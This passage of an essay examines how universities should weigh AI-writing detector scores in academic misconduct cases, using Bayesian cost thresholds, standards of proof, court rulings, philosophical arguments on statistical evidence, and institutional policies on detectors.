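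Missed cases may also be common. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites research by England's higher-education regulator and the charity Advance HE. The research found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own.

### Why theory doesn't supply the 1%

Combining the cost rule with Bayes' rule gives a cutoff for the likelihood ratio. With a base rate of b, the institution should act when

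likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b)/b

This rule has the same form as the most powerful test, which flags every text whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff c. They differ only in how they set c. The most powerful test sets it to give a false-positive rate (FPR) fixed in advance, while this rule calculates c from the costs and the base rate, and c then determines the FPR.

The difference can be large. The next table uses the earlier example, in which human and AI scores follow bell curves three standard deviations apart. With a 1% false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 12.

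| Base rate | Cost ratio at which a 1% FPR is best | Best FPR if a wrong accusation is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.007% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.13% |
| 30% | 5.1 | 0.54% |
| 50% | 11.9 | 1.2% |

A 1% false-positive rate is about right for an institution that considers a wrong accusation 12 times as bad as a missed case, if AI wrote half of the essays. If AI wrote only one in 100, the same rate makes sense only if the institution considers a missed case eight times as bad as a wrong accusation. Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to weigh the two errors, and later detection theory has not replaced that judgement.

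A fixed FPR still has advantages. An institution can set it without estimating a base rate or putting a number on a student's distress, and can publish and check it. A fixed FPR also gives honest students in different classes the same chance of triggering action. Under the cost rule, an honest student in the last row of the table is about 160 times as likely to trigger action as one in the first row, only because more classmates used AI.

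An institution can combine the two approaches by capping the false-positive rate and also requiring a high enough posterior probability that AI wrote the text. The cap alone isn't enough because, in a class where AI wrote 1% of essays, an essay that scores just over the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate has only an 11% chance of being AI-written.

### Drafts, cases and penalties

The harm a mistake would do depends on how the institution responds to a flag, so different responses require different probabilities of AI authorship. The student's score of 93 had a likelihood ratio of 39, which gives a posterior probability of 81% at a 10% base rate. The course forbids AI assistance, so AI authorship would also breach its rules. The ratios used below to compare these harms are invented.

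| Act | Cost of acting wrongly, relative to a missed case | Probability needed | Is 81% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for drafts | 1 to 5 | 17% | yes |
| Open a case | 3 to 1 | 75% | yes |
| Fail the assignment | 10 to 1 | 91% | no |
| Expel the student | 100 to 1 | 99% | no |

The base rate, which is the share of submissions written by AI, affects the decisions in the middle rows. If it is 6%, the probability that a flagged submission was written by AI is 71%, which is too low to open a case. That probability rises to 97% if the base rate is 42%, which is enough to fail the assignment.

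Asking for drafts also helps because the answer can change the next decision. In the earlier example, a gradual version history lowered the posterior from 81% to 49%, so the instructor should drop the matter. A single large paste with a likelihood ratio of 10 would instead raise it to 98%, which is enough for a failing grade but not for expulsion.

But asking for evidence can also harm students. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that integrity officers at Australian Catholic University asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university has since ended. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is unfair to penalise students for lacking drafts if nobody had told them to keep any.

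Opening a case can do as much damage as a penalty. Bergin describes a nursing student whose transcript read "results withheld" for the six months the university took to clear her. She believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate position. If a case has such effects, a cost ratio of 3 to 1 is far too low, and at 10 to 1 the score of 93 wouldn't justify opening a case. A university that wants to investigate on weaker evidence could first make investigations less harmful, for instance by finishing them quickly and releasing the student's other results.

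### Standards of proof

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence. The university has to show that misconduct is more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues list universities in Australia, Britain and Canada that use this standard.

Read literally, the balance of probabilities means acting whenever guilt is more than 50% likely. That threshold minimizes expected harm only if punishing an innocent student is as bad as failing to catch a guilty one. This may be a reasonable assumption when the penalty is a compulsory workshop, but it is hard to defend when the penalty is expulsion. A university that uses a single standard for all cases can partly avoid this problem by keeping penalties light when the evidence only just meets the standard.

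Dutch universities have to meet a higher standard. *CBE Z26002057 Fraude* (2026), a decision by the University of Groningen's examination appeals board, states that an examination board must establish fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach a number to that phrase. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a conviction requires about 91% certainty of guilt, though many people would want more.

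Each of these standards applies to the probability of misconduct given all the evidence, so a detector score of 93 doesn't by itself meet a 91% standard.

### What courts have decided

The best-known American case began in November 2024, when a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York submitted a history essay. A tutor from the university's programme for students with autism and related conditions had helped with it. Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. The professor gave it a zero and filed a misconduct report. The academic integrity officer then recorded a violation and required the student to attend a plagiarism workshop.

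The student challenged the decision in court under a New York procedure that allowed the judge to consider only whether the university had acted arbitrarily or had failed to follow its own rules. In January 2026, the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from the student's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

Marber found that the accusation had no rational basis, relying on an email the professor sent after the university recorded the violation. In it, he wrote that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and he advised the student to contest the finding. The university had also denied the student an adviser of his choice, failed to consider results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written, and let the officer who made the original decision rule on the appeal.

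Accounts of the ruling differ. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found the student had not used AI to cheat, but the opinion contains no such finding. *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a summary by the law firm LCW, describes the case as about fair process and the lack of a rational basis, which matches the opinion. Another law firm, Steptoe, counts the case as a success for the student and reports that the court refused to dismiss it, but leaves out that the court also annulled the university's finding.

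The opinion doesn't assess Turnitin's accuracy either. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued in court papers that the product was reliable and that the professor's judgement was based on ten years of grading. Marber didn't need to decide whether that was true. She criticised the university partly for ignoring detector results in the student's favour, so the ruling is not a general rejection of detectors.

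Dubai's Court of Cassation reached the opposite outcome in October 2026, in a case with much stronger evidence. Ali (2026) reports in *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct* that a university had dismissed a master's student in law, who argued that detection software was unreliable. The court answered that doubts about detectors didn't invalidate the other evidence. A court-appointed expert had found references to judicial rulings that didn't exist or that the thesis misrepresented. The court held that these findings supported the conclusion of misconduct, so its decision didn't depend on the detector's output.

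Invented references don't always settle a case, however. A marketing student at the University of Groningen admitted that his thesis listed works that didn't exist, but said the errors appeared when he asked ChatGPT to tidy his bibliography. The university found fraud, partly because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the bibliography and so seemed invented too. According to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), a judge at the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases, searched for the three sources himself and, for each, found a relevant work by the right author from the right year. The student also had an earlier bibliography without invented works.

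The court ruled for the student in August 2026. OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026) reports that the court thought the university should have had doubts. The facts match those in the appeals board's March decision, which had found fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The board believed that an earlier draft already contained incorrect sources, and noted that the student hadn't disputed the examples from the main text. The court and the board both required strong proof, but they reached different results because they viewed the facts differently. The judge had checked the facts with a simple search. Two other students lost their cases before the same court that summer.

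### Can a statistic justify blaming one person?

If a wrong penalty is ten times as bad as a missed case, a rule that weighs these two harms allows a penalty when the probability that AI wrote an essay exceeds 91%. The rule would even let an instructor fail every student in a class where AI wrote 95% of the essays, without reading or testing any of them.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers, who issued no tickets, sue one spectator chosen at random. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, so on the balance of probabilities the organisers should win. By the same reasoning, they could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people think the organisers should lose, and philosophers disagree about why.

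In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that the organisers lack evidence with the right causal connection to what this spectator did. If a witness saw someone climb the fence, the climbing caused the testimony. The number of unpaid seats has no such connection to any particular person. By this test, a class's base rate is not individualised evidence against a student, but a detector's flag can be, because if a model wrote the essay, the model's word choices caused the high score.

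In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher call a belief sensitive if the person holding it probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. The organisers' belief that the spectator didn't pay isn't sensitive, because they would have had the same figures and drawn the same conclusion if the spectator had paid.

They don't think courts should value knowledge for its own sake, especially if that means more mistakes. They care about sensitivity because it goes together with good incentives. Someone who will lose in court whether or not they pay has no reason to pay. Similarly, failing a whole class on its base rate would give students no reason to write their own essays. A detector with a 75% true-positive rate (TPR) and a 1% FPR does give them a reason, because writing unaided cuts a student's risk of a flag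 from 75% to 1%.

Those figures have to hold for the individual student, though. If the detector flags 90% of a particular student's honest essays, it would probably have flagged this essay whoever wrote it, so a belief based on the flag isn't sensitive. A low average FPR doesn't rule this out, because human writers vary. The detector's record on this student's own supervised work would answer the philosophical objection.

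Frederick Schauer rejects the distinction between statistical and individual evidence in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that individual evidence also depends on generalisations. We trust a witness who had good eyesight and good light because such witnesses are usually right. If a witness is right 80% of the time and a statistical method is right 99% of the time, requiring a witness instead may mean punishing more innocent people. Courts also accept DNA matches, which rely on a calculated probability of a chance match. That probability can be wrong for someone with an identical twin, just as a detector's average false-positive rate can be wrong for a student who writes like a language model.

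This last argument is persuasive about flags but less so about base rates. A posterior probability combines the flag, which depends on the student's own text, with the base rate, which depends on what other students did. In the bell-curve example, a score just over the threshold gives a posterior of 90% with a prior of 42%, but only 57% with a prior of 10%. An institution that doesn't want to blame students for their classmates' conduct could require evidence strong enough to act on at a modest prior, whatever the class's actual rate.

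### The case for keeping detectors out

Bassett and colleagues argue that universities should not use detectors in misconduct cases at all, mainly because nobody can verify a result. A developer can test a detector on texts of known origin, but when it flags a student's essay, no outside evidence can prove who wrote it. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, identifies a source that everyone at the hearing can read.

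They also argue that the usual ways of confirming a flag don't help. Staff who have seen a flag look for typical AI phrases, and find them even in human writing because models learned those phrases from people. Agreement between detectors may reflect shared flaws, which they compare to a consensus among phrenologists. A student may confess under pressure. An AI agent can write and revise a document step by step, leaving a version history that looks human.

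Their statistical argument is that a university can't know how likely a flagged paper is to be AI-written, because it doesn't know its base rate, the share of all its papers that are AI-written. With a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% true-positive rate, a flagged paper has a 47.6% chance of being AI-written at a base rate of 1%, 90.9% at 10% and 97.5% at 30%. They list detector results, style, earlier writing and missing drafts among the kinds of evidence that can never meet a "more likely than not" standard, even in combination.

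That conclusion goes further than their example allows. The probability that AI wrote a flagged paper is uncertain, but the plausible range doesn't always include values on both sides of 50%. With their detector, the probability exceeds 50% whenever AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the papers, and two of their three cases are well above that. Even if the base rate is unknown, the share of papers that the detector flags limits how many of its flags can be false.

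The argument about verification also confuses conclusive proof with proof on the balance of probabilities. No evidence can conclusively show who wrote most essays, but the balance of probabilities doesn't require that. Testers can measure how often a detector is wrong on supervised essays by similar students, which is the usual basis for trusting a test whose individual results nobody can check. Bassett and colleagues themselves call a student's inability to discuss the work strong evidence, although a conversation can't conclusively establish authorship either.

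Their objection is stronger when it concerns the accused student's chance to respond. A student can read an alleged source and point out that the passages differ, but has no comparable way to dispute a detector's score. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) makes this point in recommending that instructors avoid detectors, and notes that the University of British Columbia gave the same reason for never enabling Turnitin's. Bassett and colleagues also make a good point about mixed authorship. If a course permits brainstorming and editing with AI but not drafting, even a correct flag may not show whether the student used AI to draft.

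They add that even a detector with no false positives would be unfair, because students who know how to disguise AI text would escape detection. In their example, the detector correctly flags 23 of 50 reports and misses 11 others that AI wrote. The misses are a reason not to treat unflagged work as honest, but they don't make the 23 findings wrong. The unfairness is worse if students can buy better tools to avoid detection.

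Many universities have dropped detectors or never adopted them. Mount Royal University lists Vanderbilt, which disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, and the Australian National University and Western University, which stopped using it in January 2024. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites the cost, research on bias, and internal tests in which the detector more than once scored human text as 100% AI. Those errors don't give a false-positive rate without the number of texts tested. Dalhousie University doesn't use detectors because it believes privacy law bars staff from submitting students' work to them.

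Much of the evidence behind these decisions is old. The accuracy studies that Mount Royal University cites are from 2023 and 2024, including one in which none of 14 detectors reached 80% accuracy. The best current products do far better on unaided human text, so an institution deciding today would need newer studies. Better accuracy wouldn't remove the objections about privacy, permitted assistance or the student's ability to respond.

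### A score as the start of an inquiry

Turnitin takes a middle position. Its *AI Writing Detection* warns that the score "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Its *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* recommends using the score to start a conversation and leaves the decision about misconduct to the instructor. This fits the cost rule, since a flag can easily be enough reason to question a student but not to penalize them. The writing teacher Anna Mills takes roughly this approach. In *A brief update*, she tells students that she may ask to discuss their writing process before grading an essay, and that she won't assume they are dishonest.

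Washington State University had a rule against relying on a detector alone, but instructors brought such cases anyway. The hearing board enforced the rule, and 33% of its AI-related cases ended in "not responsible" for this reason. That figure doesn't measure how many of the accused were innocent, because the board also had to clear guilty students when a flag was the only evidence. Davis also pointed out that students couldn't see their Turnitin reports, so they couldn't raise a problem before the instructor did.

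Some staff objected when Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. The Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records their complaint that the memo justified the decision mostly by citing uses of the detector that were already forbidden. They had found its flags useful for deciding when to compare an essay with a student's earlier writing, especially in online courses. The university replied that, even so, it was receiving too many complaints from students who said instructors had wrongly accused them.

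Australian Catholic University similarly told staff, in *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, not to forward an allegation if a flag was the only evidence. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, told Bergin that the university immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone. Internal documents that Bergin obtained indicate that the university nonetheless regularly relied on the detector's report. One paramedic student supplied dozens of pages of evidence, then asked for the university's evidence and received a copy of the original assignment.

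The same documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Broadley called those figures substantially overstated, but said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Many students therefore went through an investigation without a finding against them. That quarter isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes cases unrelated to AI and because dismissal could mean innocence or insufficient evidence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

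Another weakness of a ban on detector-only cases is that any second piece of evidence satisfies it, however weak. Suppose a flag has a likelihood ratio of 75, which gives a posterior of 89% at a 10% base rate. The instructor adds that the essay sounds like ChatGPT, but this instructor's impressions have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, like those of the inexperienced readers in the earlier study. The case now satisfies the rule, although the posterior has risen only to 90%. A better rule would require the second piece of evidence to raise the posterior substantially.

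### An audited detector as evidence

Universities that give up detectors still have to judge suspicious essays. Instructors may rely on their own impressions, whose error rates nobody has measured. The University of Sydney, which has never given its staff detectors, cites a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues in which experienced teachers recognised only 38% of AI texts and were overconfident in their judgements. Steptoe describes a case from October 2025, *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court in Minnesota upheld the expulsion of a doctoral student accused of using AI in an exam. The case involved no detector, and the professor had relied on how the answers differed from the student's earlier style and on ideas in them that the class hadn't covered. The court found the process fair because the student had detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal.

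If a university may use that kind of judgement, it seems odd to exclude a detector whose false-positive rate it has measured. The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector. *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, published by the university, cites significant benefits as well as limitations, and advises against using the detector on passages shorter than 300 words.

The cost rule determines how low the policy cap on false positives must be. Suppose that AI wrote 10% of essays and the detector catches 75% of them. For a flag alone to make it 91% likely that AI wrote an essay, the flag's likelihood ratio must be at least 90, so the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.83%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an auditor would need to test about 360 independent human essays and find none flagged. For a flag alone to reach the 99% probability needed for expulsion, the false-positive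 rate could be at most 0.083%, and the same audit would take about 3,600 essays.

These audits limit only the average FPR. In the earlier example, the FPR was one in 10,000 for most students, but there was a 5% chance that it was 20% for the accused. The posterior after a flag from this detector would be 89%, just short of what a failing grade requires. If the detector had flagged none of ten supervised essays by the same student, the posterior would be 98.6%, assuming that those essays resemble the student's coursework. That would be enough to fail the assignment but not to expel the student.

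An audit also gives accused students something to examine. They can't check why an essay scored 93, but they can ask which texts the university used, whether those texts were written under similar conditions, and how many the detector flagged. Steptoe advises universities to let students challenge a detector's reliability at the hearing, and an audit would give them the information to do so. The university would have to repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the product. Mills saw significantly more essays flagged as likely AI in autumn 2025 and suspected that Turnitin had changed its algorithm, but she couldn't tell from the flags alone whether the detector or the students had changed.
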